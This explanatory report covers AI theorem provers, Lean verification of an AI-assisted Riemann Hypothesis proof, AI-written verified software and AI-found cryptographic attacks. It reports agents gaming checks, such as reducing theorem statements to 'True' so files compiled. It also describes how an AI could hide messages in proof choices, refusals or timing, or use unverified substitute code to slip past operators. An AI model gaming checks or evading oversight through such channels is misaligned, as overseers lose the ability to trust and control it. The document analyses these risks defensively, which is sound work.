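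Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. Lean's official kernel checked the proof. If Claude had exploited a flaw in that kernel, the proof would guarantee nothing, although con-leche might still work. There is no sign that this happened, and anyone can check the proof again with a different kernel. But people increasingly depend on AI systems to build the tools they use to check AI systems.

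Running the files is a separate risk, because a hostile Lean file can do damage even if every kernel works correctly. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. His machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

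A safer procedure is to compile the files in isolation and export the finished proof as plain data. The checkers can then read the data without running any of the original code. Lean's new checking command does both steps inside a sandbox by default.

### Messages in valid proofs

Even if the statement is right, the checkers work and the code is harmless, people may still be able to misuse the theorem itself, such as one about fast factoring, and no proof checker tests for this.

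The prover also chooses which valid proof to return. In the small theorem about p and q, a prover that has split the goal in two can prove p first or q first. Lean accepts both versions, so the order could stand for a 0 or a 1. A longer proof with 1,000 free choices between two equivalent steps could encode 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a short sentence of instructions.

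A mathematician reading the proof wouldn't notice such a message, so it couldn't persuade her of anything. Its most likely readers are other AI systems, such as another copy of the prover or a later model trained on the proof.

Operators can remove much of this freedom by deleting comments, renaming every variable and sorting independent steps into a fixed order. They can't easily remove choices about a proof's content. For example, if one proof of a theorem reveals a new way to attack a code and another doesn't, the prover's output determines whether readers learn the attack.

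### Answers the system can't choose

The simplest way to remove the choice is to discard the proof and release only one bit, as in the one-bit oracle. But if operators extract a whole design bit by bit, the system can still influence the result by withholding proofs.

Paul Christiano's 2010 LessWrong post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* describes a way to get useful output from an AI that its operators assume to be hostile. His box uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Anyone looking at the machine sees only scrambled numbers, so the AI can't communicate through its memory or its electrical activity. The operators decrypt only an output that has passed an automatic check.

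The box controls how information gets out. To control what the output contains, the operators can ask yes-or-no questions about something that has only one correct value, and require a proof of each answer, whether it is yes or no. For example, to find the smallest factor of 221 above 1, which they know is at most 16, they can halve the range with each question.

| Is the smallest factor at most … | Answer | Remaining possibilities |
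|---|---|---|
| 8? | No | 9 to 16 |
| 12? | No | 13 to 16 |
| 14? | Yes | 13 or 14 |
| 13? | Yes | 13 |

Four yes-or-no questions are enough because they have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of answers. The factorisation 221 = 13 × 17 proves all four answers, since a verifier can multiply the two numbers and confirm that both are prime. The system can't steer the operators towards 17, because it would need to prove that 221 has no smaller prime factor, and 13 is one.

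A "no" is harder to prove for some other questions. If the operators ask for the alphabetically first design that meets a specification, a "no" means that every design up to some point fails, and a written proof of this could be impossibly long. An interactive proof, in which the verifier asks the prover a series of unpredictable questions, can be much shorter.

One standard method turns the specification into a polynomial with one variable for each bit of the design. The polynomial equals 1 for each design that works and 0 for each that doesn't, so "no design works" becomes the claim that its values over all designs add up to 0. In the first round, the prover leaves the first variable open, sums over all the others, and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number r and asks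 the prover to justify the polynomial's value at r. Each round fixes one more variable, until the verifier can calculate the last value itself.

A prover that starts with a false total has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If the verifier picks r at random from a billion possible values, the chance that the wrong polynomial matches the right one at r is at most three in a billion. If they don't match, the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts the false total is at most about three in a million. An honest prover also cannot hide a message, because only one polynomial is correct in each round.

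The drawback is that the prover generally has to add up values for every possible design, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ designs of 1,000 bits. No computer could do that, however intelligent its software. The method is practical only when the problem has structure that shortens the sum, or when both answers have short proofs, as in factoring.

Even if a machine checks every proof, the system can still convey information by refusing to answer. If the operators stop at the first refusal, a system given 1,000 questions can convey about 10 bits, because it can refuse at any one of the questions or answer them all, which makes 1,001 possible outcomes. If the operators carry on after each refusal, the pattern of answers and refusals can convey up to 1,000 bits. A system could also prove everything except the results that would help people control it, and the operators would struggle to distinguish this from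 a lack of ability.

The system can also choose when to deliver each proof. If the operators can distinguish 1,024 possible arrival times, each answer can convey 10 extra bits. They can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time and treating late proofs as refusals. The system can still be late on purpose, which conveys the same information as refusing to answer.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

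The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude is a good test of machine checking, because nobody could have checked it any other way. Mint reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 as a Lean library of about 17 million lines.

The next day, the developer communities of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in it and explains how they tested it using four criteria that Xena had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

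Volunteers checked the statement first. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes as part of a larger project on the zeta function and its relatives. People had written and vetted this version before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

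Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Several checkers written in different programming languages, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted it. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with the result.

Checkers also have to look for extra assumptions. Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, so someone could "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis by declaring it an axiom. Andrew Sutherland at MIT kept a public log of the checks. It shows that the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

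The accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had checked the export by 21 November. The communities' statement lists it among the programs that had, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that in Sutherland's log the kernel was still rechecking the full export a day later. The two may refer to different people's runs. By then other checkers had accepted the whole export, so the difference hardly affects the case for the proof.

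These checks guard thoroughly against proving the wrong statement and against flaws in the checker, and only partly against harmful code. The inert export protected the verdict from such code, but dozens of volunteers had to run the library to compile it, which exposed their computers.

The checks also can't detect a message hidden in the choice of proof steps, because a proof checker would accept the library with or without it. If the library contained only one free choice between two equivalent steps in every 100 lines, those choices could carry 170,000 bits, or about 3,500 words of English. There is no evidence that Claude hid anything this way, and a proof that so many people were about to study would be an odd place for a message of that length.

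Certification also does not amount to acceptance by mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

### Checking hundreds of results at once

OpenAI's October release had much less of this protection. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of its 372 results (about 156) came with a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The zeta result was among the easiest to confirm, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

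A month later, Xena found that 290 theorems in the release came with some Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had confirmed the conjecture, but a reader who saw the paper and the code together could easily assume it had.

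Formal proof seemed to help where OpenAI used it. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The company plans to add more formal proofs as it obtains them, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

As the number of formal proofs grows, so will the number of formal statements that people have to read. The Riemann Hypothesis was famous enough for dozens of volunteers to set aside their other work, and its statement was already in Mathlib. Most of the other results have neither advantage. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but a mathematician who reads 500 lines of definitions an hour would need 20 hours to confirm that 10,000 lines describe the Hodge conjecture.

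## Is a theorem prover also a general writer of software?

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker, so the kernel that checks mathematical proofs can also check a proof that a program meets its specification. If writing software is a kind of theorem proving, a strong enough prover can write any program that somebody can describe exactly. Its ability would then extend beyond mathematics, even if every task it received looked like a theorem.

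### Proofs as programs

The logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard discovered a correspondence between proofs and programs that is now named after them. Lean relies on this correspondence when it treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a program of that type. Nicolaas de Bruijn reached the same idea independently while designing Automath, a formal language for proofs that he began in 1967.

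For example, the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" swaps two proofs, and a function written the same way would turn the pair (7, red) into (red, 7). Other parts of a proof also have counterparts in programming:

| In a proof | In a program |
|---|---|
| "p and q" | A pair |
| "If p, then q" | A function from p to q |
| A lemma | A subroutine |
| A distinction between cases | An if-then-else |
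| Induction | Recursion |
| "There is an x such that …" | An x, with evidence that it fits |

The last row shows how a proof can contain useful software. A proof that something exists is constructive if it shows how to build that thing. One theorem that can be proved this way is that every list of numbers has a rearrangement in increasing order.

The proof starts with a lemma that if a list is sorted, we can add one more number, a, and still find a sorted rearrangement. If the list is empty, a on its own is sorted. Otherwise, call the first number b. If a is at most b, we put a at the front. If a is larger, we leave b where it is and apply the lemma to a and the rest of the list, which is shorter.

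The theorem follows by induction. The empty list is already sorted. For any other list, we set the first number aside, take a sorted rearrangement of the rest, and use the lemma to put the first number back. If we now delete everything that only argues that the result is correct, this Lean program remains:

```
def place (a : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []     => [a]
  | b :: s => if a ≤ b then a :: b :: s else b :: place a s

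def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | []     => []
  | a :: l => place a (sort l)
```

`[]` is the empty list, and `b :: s` is a list that starts with b and continues with s. The function `place` is the lemma and `sort` is the theorem. Given 3, 1, 2, the program works from the last number to the first. It starts with 2, places 1 in front of it, and then moves 3 past both, which gives 1, 2, 3. Programmers call this method insertion sort.

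A different proof of the same theorem gives a different program. Insertion sort needs about 500 billion comparisons for a million numbers that start in decreasing order. A proof that cuts the list in half, sorts both halves and merges them gives a program that needs about 20 million. A third proof picks, from all arrangements of the list, the one with the fewest pairs out of order. That arrangement must be sorted, because if two neighbours were still out of order, swapping them would leave fewer such pairs. The proof is valid, but a list of 20 numbers has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years.

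Many proofs contain no usable program. For example, it is a theorem that for every computer program there is a correct answer, yes or no, to whether it ever stops. The classical one-line proof is that the program either stops or doesn't, and in each case one answer is correct. If that line contained a method for finding the answer, the method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Most of Mathlib permits this kind of reasoning. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be no more useful as software, because the corresponding function would take a nontrivial zero of the zeta function and return only a proof that its real part is 1/2.

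### Asking for the program directly

Few people would wait for a useful program to turn up inside a proof. They can ask the prover for a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 such tasks in Lean, give the example of a program that removes the item at position k from a list. The specification has a precondition, that position k exists, and a postcondition with three parts:

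1. The new list is one item shorter.
2. The items before position k are the same as before.
3. Each later item has moved forward by one place.

If we count positions from 0, removing position 2 from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 must give 1, 2, 4, 5. Without the third part, a program that returned 1, 2, 4, 4 would also meet the specification, and a prover could supply a valid proof that it did.

Such a request is an existence theorem, which claims that some program's output meets the postcondition for every allowed input. A prover that proves these theorems by building the program is a program synthesiser, and it can work on anything its users can specify. For example, they could ask for an optimiser that takes a road map and a set of addresses and returns a shortest route.

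Parts of AI systems can have exact specifications too. The operators could supply a billion bytes of ordinary text and ask for a program under 100 million bytes that prints exactly that text. Ordinary file compression would not get it that small. A program that short would have to exploit a great many of the regularities in the language that a language model also learns. The person who proposed the self-improving oracle scored on an idealised computer saw a more direct danger, that someone could ask a mathematical oracle for a utility maximiser and so obtain an agent.

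An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents looked for faster versions of Lean programs and proved that each replacement gave the same output for every input. They succeeded on 156 of VERINA's 189 programs and produced another 92 faster functions for 17 larger projects. Someone could use the same method to ask for a faster version of the software that trains a neural network. But the new version would have to reproduce every rounding error, and many of the tricks that speed up AI training change the rounding.

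Speed is awkward to specify. Lean's logic treats two functions as equal if they always give the same output, so insertion sort and the 77-year method are the same function. Users who want a guarantee of speed have to define what counts as a step and reason about the program's text. Otherwise, the prover may ignore speed. *P³* (2026) reports that agents sometimes met VERINA's specifications with exponential-time programs, whose running time multiplies with each item added to the input.

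### What exact specifications cost

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts the effort of developing seL4, the small core of an operating system, at more than 20 person-years. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, so that is roughly two lines per person per working day. According to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first verified version of CompCert, a compiler for C, took about three person-years.

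CompCert's main theorem is that whenever the compiler succeeds, the machine-level program does only what the original C program allows. To state this theorem, CompCert's developers had to define what every construct in C means and what every machine instruction does. Defining C was possible because it is a human invention with a written standard. Nobody has a comparable definition of a well-run hospital or a stable government, so a prover can't write a program that provably brings one about.

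AI has greatly reduced the work of producing the proofs. Wang and colleagues report that one expert directing a team of AI agents moved CompCert from Rocq, another proof checker, to Lean in about six weeks. The original had 149,038 lines. Of the expert's 1,071 interventions, only three gave technical direction, and nearly all the rest concerned workflow and coordination. GPT-6 Astra then spent 24 hours improving the Lean version. Test programs compiled with the resulting compiler ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert, and the main theorem still held.

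These six weeks are much better evidence of how much work proving takes than of how much work specifying takes, because the agents had a complete set of definitions to translate. Even so, the first audit of the translation found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to `True`. Lean accepts a proof of `True`, so the files compiled. The audit caught the errors by comparing the statements with the originals, but a program that nobody had specified before would have no original statements to compare.

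### How well current systems write verified code

Writing verified software from a description in ordinary language requires writing the code, a specification and a proof, and benchmarks can score each skill separately. VERINA tests the code by running it, compares the specification with one that people wrote, and uses Lean to check the proof. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for the language Rust, using 1,006 programming-contest problems. The table gives the best scores in per cent, with one attempt per task.

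| Benchmark and model | Specification | Code | Proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 52.3 | 72.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57.2 | 97.5 | 13.8 | 6.8 |

CLEVER, a set of 161 problems, is stricter about specifications. The model has to write a specification and prove that it is equivalent to a hidden one written by a human, then write a program and prove that it meets the human specification. The best systems in 2025 completed both parts for one problem.

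Proof was the weakest skill on both benchmarks in the table, but models with more time and constant feedback from Lean have since nearly mastered it for small programs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a proof among many copies of Claude Fable 5. The system settled all 189 VERINA tasks by proving either that the supplied program meets its specification or that it doesn't. It also proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, without extra training for either subject.

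The company Asymptotic reports a similar result on VeriContest with its own product. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the programs and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. GPT-5.5's 13.8% came from single attempts in a different proof system, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

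Success on small exercises doesn't yet extend to all real code. Many of the difficulties come from the limits of the machine. The average of two numbers is half their sum, but in a program that stores numbers in 32 bits, the sum of two billion and two billion is too large to store, so a proof has to rule that case out. When Ganguly and colleagues gave their prover 2,000 statements about Rust programs with such complications, it proved 52.7% of them within half an hour each.

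Whole projects are even harder, because a change to one function can break proofs elsewhere. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 multi-module projects. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. In a few cases, agents made the proofs easier by replacing an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one.

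Nearly all of these results come from general language models, which were trained on a great deal of code, and training on mathematics tends to improve such models' coding further. In the original VERINA tests, Goedel-Prover-V2, a language model specialised in theorem proving, proved 11.2% of the tasks in one attempt, more than twice as many as o3. Later that year, Harmonic's Aristotle proved 160 and disproved another 23, according to Ganguly and colleagues' survey of earlier results. Skill at proving theorems therefore seems to carry over to proofs about programs. Neither system is strictly mathematics-only, so the remaining experiment is to give specifications to a prover trained without any ordinary code and count how many programs it can write.

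Even people find it hard to write correct specifications. Thakur and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each CLEVER specification, and others spent 15 minutes reviewing it. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) nevertheless found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 15 cases, the specification had "p and q" where it needed "if p, then q". AI agents still certified programs against dozens of the faulty specifications.

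For another 13 problems, the human specification was sound, but the agents' specifications followed a different but equally defensible reading of the description. A better prover can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because it concerns what the person asking for the program wanted.

### Defenders and attackers

Omohundro has asked whether strong provers will help defenders or attackers first. The same skill could help both. A typical security hole allows some input to make a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. The defender wants a proof that no such input exists, and the attacker wants an example of one. Ganguly and colleagues' prover looks for both a proof and a disproof of each statement it receives. Given 600 statements from existing verification projects, it proved 588 and disproved nine. A disproof of a safety claim can point an attacker towards the fault, although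 turning a fault into a working attack usually takes more work.

Attacking existing software is easier than defending it, because attackers need only one hole while defenders have to cover every part of the program. The best agent on Vero left more than a third of the projects unfinished, which would have given an attacker plenty of places to look. Attackers can also manage without a careful specification, since a crash is often enough to reveal a flaw. After repairing a program, defenders still have to get people to install the new version.

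Defenders have the advantage in new software. They can run the prover before anyone else sees the program, and they can rewrite code that is hard to verify. A correct proof also stays valid, so even an attacker with a much stronger prover has to look for a weakness the specification doesn't cover, such as the program's running time, which can reveal a secret key even when every answer is right.

If everybody got strong provers at once, attackers would therefore probably benefit first, and defenders would catch up as verified programs replaced old ones. Developers could shorten the dangerous period by giving defenders access first. Cheap proofs would also help, since a company that pays a dollar or two per theorem can afford to verify programs that nobody would have spent person-years on.

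### Who writes the specification

If a prover is strong enough to build programs on request, its ability can't be confined to mathematics. Its builders could refuse requests for programs, but an operator could make the same request in another form, such as by asking the prover to settle the claim that no program meets a certain specification. The natural way to disprove that claim is to produce such a program.

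A prover can write software for use outside mathematics even if its own knowledge and goals are limited to mathematics. For example, it could write the control software for a missile from equations of motion and a target condition, without any information about what a missile is or any goal for it. The person who wrote the specification supplies both the knowledge and the purpose, so harmless use depends on that person.

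The prover still decides whatever the specification leaves open, and it may also find a way around the specification. Lean lets programmers attach substitute code to a definition to make it run faster, without proving that the two agree. The computer then runs code that the proof doesn't cover. Ye and colleagues had to screen for this trick in Vero. A prover with goals of its own could use the trick to deliver a harmful program with a valid proof, unless the operators banned such substitutions.

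People whose goals are already stated exactly would gain the most from a strong prover. Chip designers have precise descriptions of what a circuit must do, and AI developers have programs they want to run faster. A politician who wants to win an election has no such specification, but could hire people to break that goal into smaller tasks, some of which a prover could do.

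## Can a purely mathematical result do damage?

A discovery in number theory can expose secrets, because banks, companies and governments now protect theirs with RSA, a code based on prime numbers. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that anyone was very unlikely to find one for many years. For number theory, he was right for about three decades. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented essentially the same code as RSA, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, whose initials gave RSA its name, found the code in 1977 and published it.

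### Why a code's security is a conjecture

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. RSA lets strangers exchange them without that step. The owner of an RSA key multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product along with an exponent. With the primes 5 and 11, the product is 55, and the exponent can be 3. To send the number 4, a stranger raises it to the third power, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 9. The owner raises 9 to the seventh power, divides by 55 and gets back the remainder 4. The exponent 7 is secret, but anyone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can work it out, so real keys use primes of about 300 digits.

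Nobody has proved that factoring such products is hard. People believe it is hard because many mathematicians have looked for a fast method on ordinary computers and failed. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* reports that the cryptographer Tal Rabin called such assumptions, in some ways, a social belief system, in which trust grows the longer a code survives. A proof would be extremely hard to get because it would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether some problems are much harder to solve than to check. The main exception to this reliance on unproven assumptions is a code whose random key is as long as the message and never reused. It is provably unbreakable but too cumbersome for most purposes.

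A mathematical discovery alone can suddenly weaken a code, though not a steel safe, because the code's security depends on nobody knowing a faster way to break it. Even a verified RSA program would offer no protection against a fast factoring method.

In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast factoring method for quantum computers that could, in theory, break RSA encryption. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography’s Future Will Be Quantum-Safe. Here’s How It Will Work* (2022) describes how this led researchers to look for "post-quantum" codes that quantum computers couldn't break. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to threaten RSA, but according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the US government has told its agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and nearly everything else by 2035, 41 years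 after Shor's discovery.

Changing codes can't repair all of the damage. The Seattle Times' *The Race to Save Our Secrets From the Computers of the Future* reports that current and former intelligence officials think China and other states are probably storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A breakthrough would therefore expose messages sent years earlier.

But Shor's discovery didn't let him decrypt anyone's messages. A faster way to break codes does immediate damage only if it works at the key sizes people use, on a machine somebody has, against a code still in use.

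### The attack on HAWK

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public contests to choose new codes. One recent candidate was HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular arrangements of points.

Quanta Magazine's example of a lattice starts from the points (101, 19) and (235, 44). Adding and subtracting copies of these two gives all the others. Producing more points is easy, but finding one close to (0, 0) is harder. Seven copies of the first minus three of the second gives (2, 1). A computer can find that point instantly in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast method for several hundred dimensions.

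HAWK publishes a disguised description of a very regular lattice, and its secret key undoes the disguise. A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that leaves it looking the same, as a quarter turn does with a square grid. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether this was possible.

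In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on the HAWK signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The expected number of operations needed to recover a key of the smallest size, HAWK-256, fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At that ratio, a job that takes three hours with the new attack would have taken about 23,000 years with the old one. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server.

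HAWK's appeal lay mostly in its small keys. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack, but the attack roughly halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed to break a key, so users would have to double the size of their keys to get back the security they thought they had.

The discovery took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices, whereas HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. That comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, since several copies worked in parallel and the human reviewers had other codes to study. Still, the person supervising wasn't an expert on lattices and mostly advised on project management. The main idea came from two copies working together. One gave up on it too early, but the other found out how to use it.

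The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. Nobody had put HAWK into service, so no user lost protection.

Anthropic announced a second result the same day, on the cipher AES, which encrypts much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing. At a billion a second, collecting them would take more than 90,000 times the age of the universe.

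The attack on HAWK is easier to check than the attack on AES because people can test whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so two researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in an idea that the model had developed in a week.

Less famous ciphers may be in more danger than AES. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2³⁰ pairs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack does not break the full cipher, but Anthropic expects language models to find weaknesses in other ciphers that protect real systems and have had too little scrutiny. Breaking an obscure cipher used in millions of old devices would do far more harm than another improvement to the attack on seven-round AES.

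### The lattice papers of November 2026

The next results concerned codes that people already use. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices that an unreleased Claude model had produced. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs data. NIST adopted both as post-quantum standards in 2024. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the programs that support or use ML-KEM.

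Both standards use structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns allow smaller keys and faster calculation. Cryptographers already had reasons to be wary of these patterns. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) warned that a quantum computer could quickly break the standard structured version of Craig Gentry's pioneering homomorphic encryption system.

The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which here means that the number of steps is n raised to a power that grows only like the logarithm of n, where n is the degree, a measure of the size of each structured block. The number of steps grows far more slowly than cryptographers expected, but it could still be large at any particular n. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps and a new one takes n to the power 12 log₂ n.

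| Degree n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁷⁶⁸ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹²⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2²³⁵² |

The new attack does far better on the last row and far worse on the first. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are on the first row, with n fixed at 256. Their designers increase security by adding blocks. The three versions of ML-KEM are called 512, 768 and 1024 because they use two, three and four blocks of 256. The computation Anthropic's algorithm needs rises very steeply with the number of blocks, so it is poorly suited to attacking standards that gain security this way.

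The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated how many quantum operations the attack would actually take. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, even for the smallest versions of the standards and with assumptions that favour the attacker. For comparison, trying every possible AES-128 key takes 2¹²⁸ attempts. Some copies of the news reports lost the superscript and give the figure as 21000, which makes the attack sound almost feasible. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer's memory, but CIRG was counting operations.

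CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. In the invented example, reducing the 12 in the exponent to 2 would make the new attack as fast as the old one at n = 256. Reducing it to 1 would bring the attack down to 2⁶⁴ steps, within reach of a large organisation if the machine were an ordinary computer. Nobody knows whether the real algorithm can be improved that much. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas, wrote before the paper came out that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which he said the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the running time grows with the number of blocks.

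Many systems combine ML-KEM with an older scheme, so that an attacker has to break both. This would protect users from a new attack that runs on ordinary computers. It gives much less protection from a quantum attack, because a machine big enough to run Anthropic's algorithm could also run Shor's, which breaks the older schemes too.

The other three papers were good news for unstructured lattices, which lack the extra patterns. According to MeriTalk, the papers show how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links can support a code, because if any fast attack on it would also solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, a fast attack probably doesn't exist. CIRG treats the findings as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers, and The Block's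 *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also became more confident in them.

Switching to unstructured systems would mean sending more data. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, calculate that the middle version of ML-KEM already sends 2,272 bytes to set up a key, compared with 64 for a modern pre-quantum method. Unstructured systems are also less suited to calculating with encrypted data. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin responded to the papers by calling for new mathematical foundations for that technology, at least as a backup. Christiano's box for a hostile AI relies on the same technology, so progress in mathematics could also weaken a safeguard meant to contain AI.

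### Attackers need methods, not proofs

A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not break any code, although primes are central to both the hypothesis and RSA. Knowing how regularly the primes are spaced doesn't reveal which two primes someone multiplied to make an RSA key. Attackers could also use the hypothesis without waiting for a proof. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann Hypothesis is true. Anyone could run the test, and a proof would only have made them surer of its answers.

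The attack on Gentry's system is similar. Its analysis relies on an unproved conjecture about numbers, but according to the cr.yp.to blog, the evidence for the conjecture is overwhelming. If the attack works, an attacker can read the messages even without a complete proof.

A proof can still lead to a method. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every method for solving certain logic puzzles must be. These attacks run on ordinary computers, and the computation they need grows slightly more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The hypothesis itself concerns logic and does not involve lattices or keys.

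A mathematical result can also look devastating and turn out to be wrong. In April 2024, Yilei Chen claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, and other researchers took eight days to find the error. In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a question about hidden symmetry closely connected to lattices. Researchers soon found critical errors, and *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) links to a refutation written in Lean. Simon posted a revised version in October.

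Even a correct solution to the problem might not have broken ML-KEM. *Beyond LWE* (2026) found that, if the problem were solved, the known links between it and ML-KEM wouldn't yield an attack at the sizes people use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes the same point about P versus NP. Even if every answer that is easy to check were also easy to find, the threat to encryption would depend on how easy the answers were to find.

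### Whether to publish

Codes become trustworthy by surviving attacks, so people who attack them in public help those who use them. NIST runs its contests to find flaws like HAWK's before anyone depends on the code. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it more.

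CIRG asks AI companies to report their failures too, including what they tried and how much effort they made. The AES work shows why effort matters. In early runs, Claude wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied block cipher, and stopped. It found the attack after a researcher told it several times to look for something difficult. A report that the model had found no weakness in AES would have meant little if based only on those early runs.

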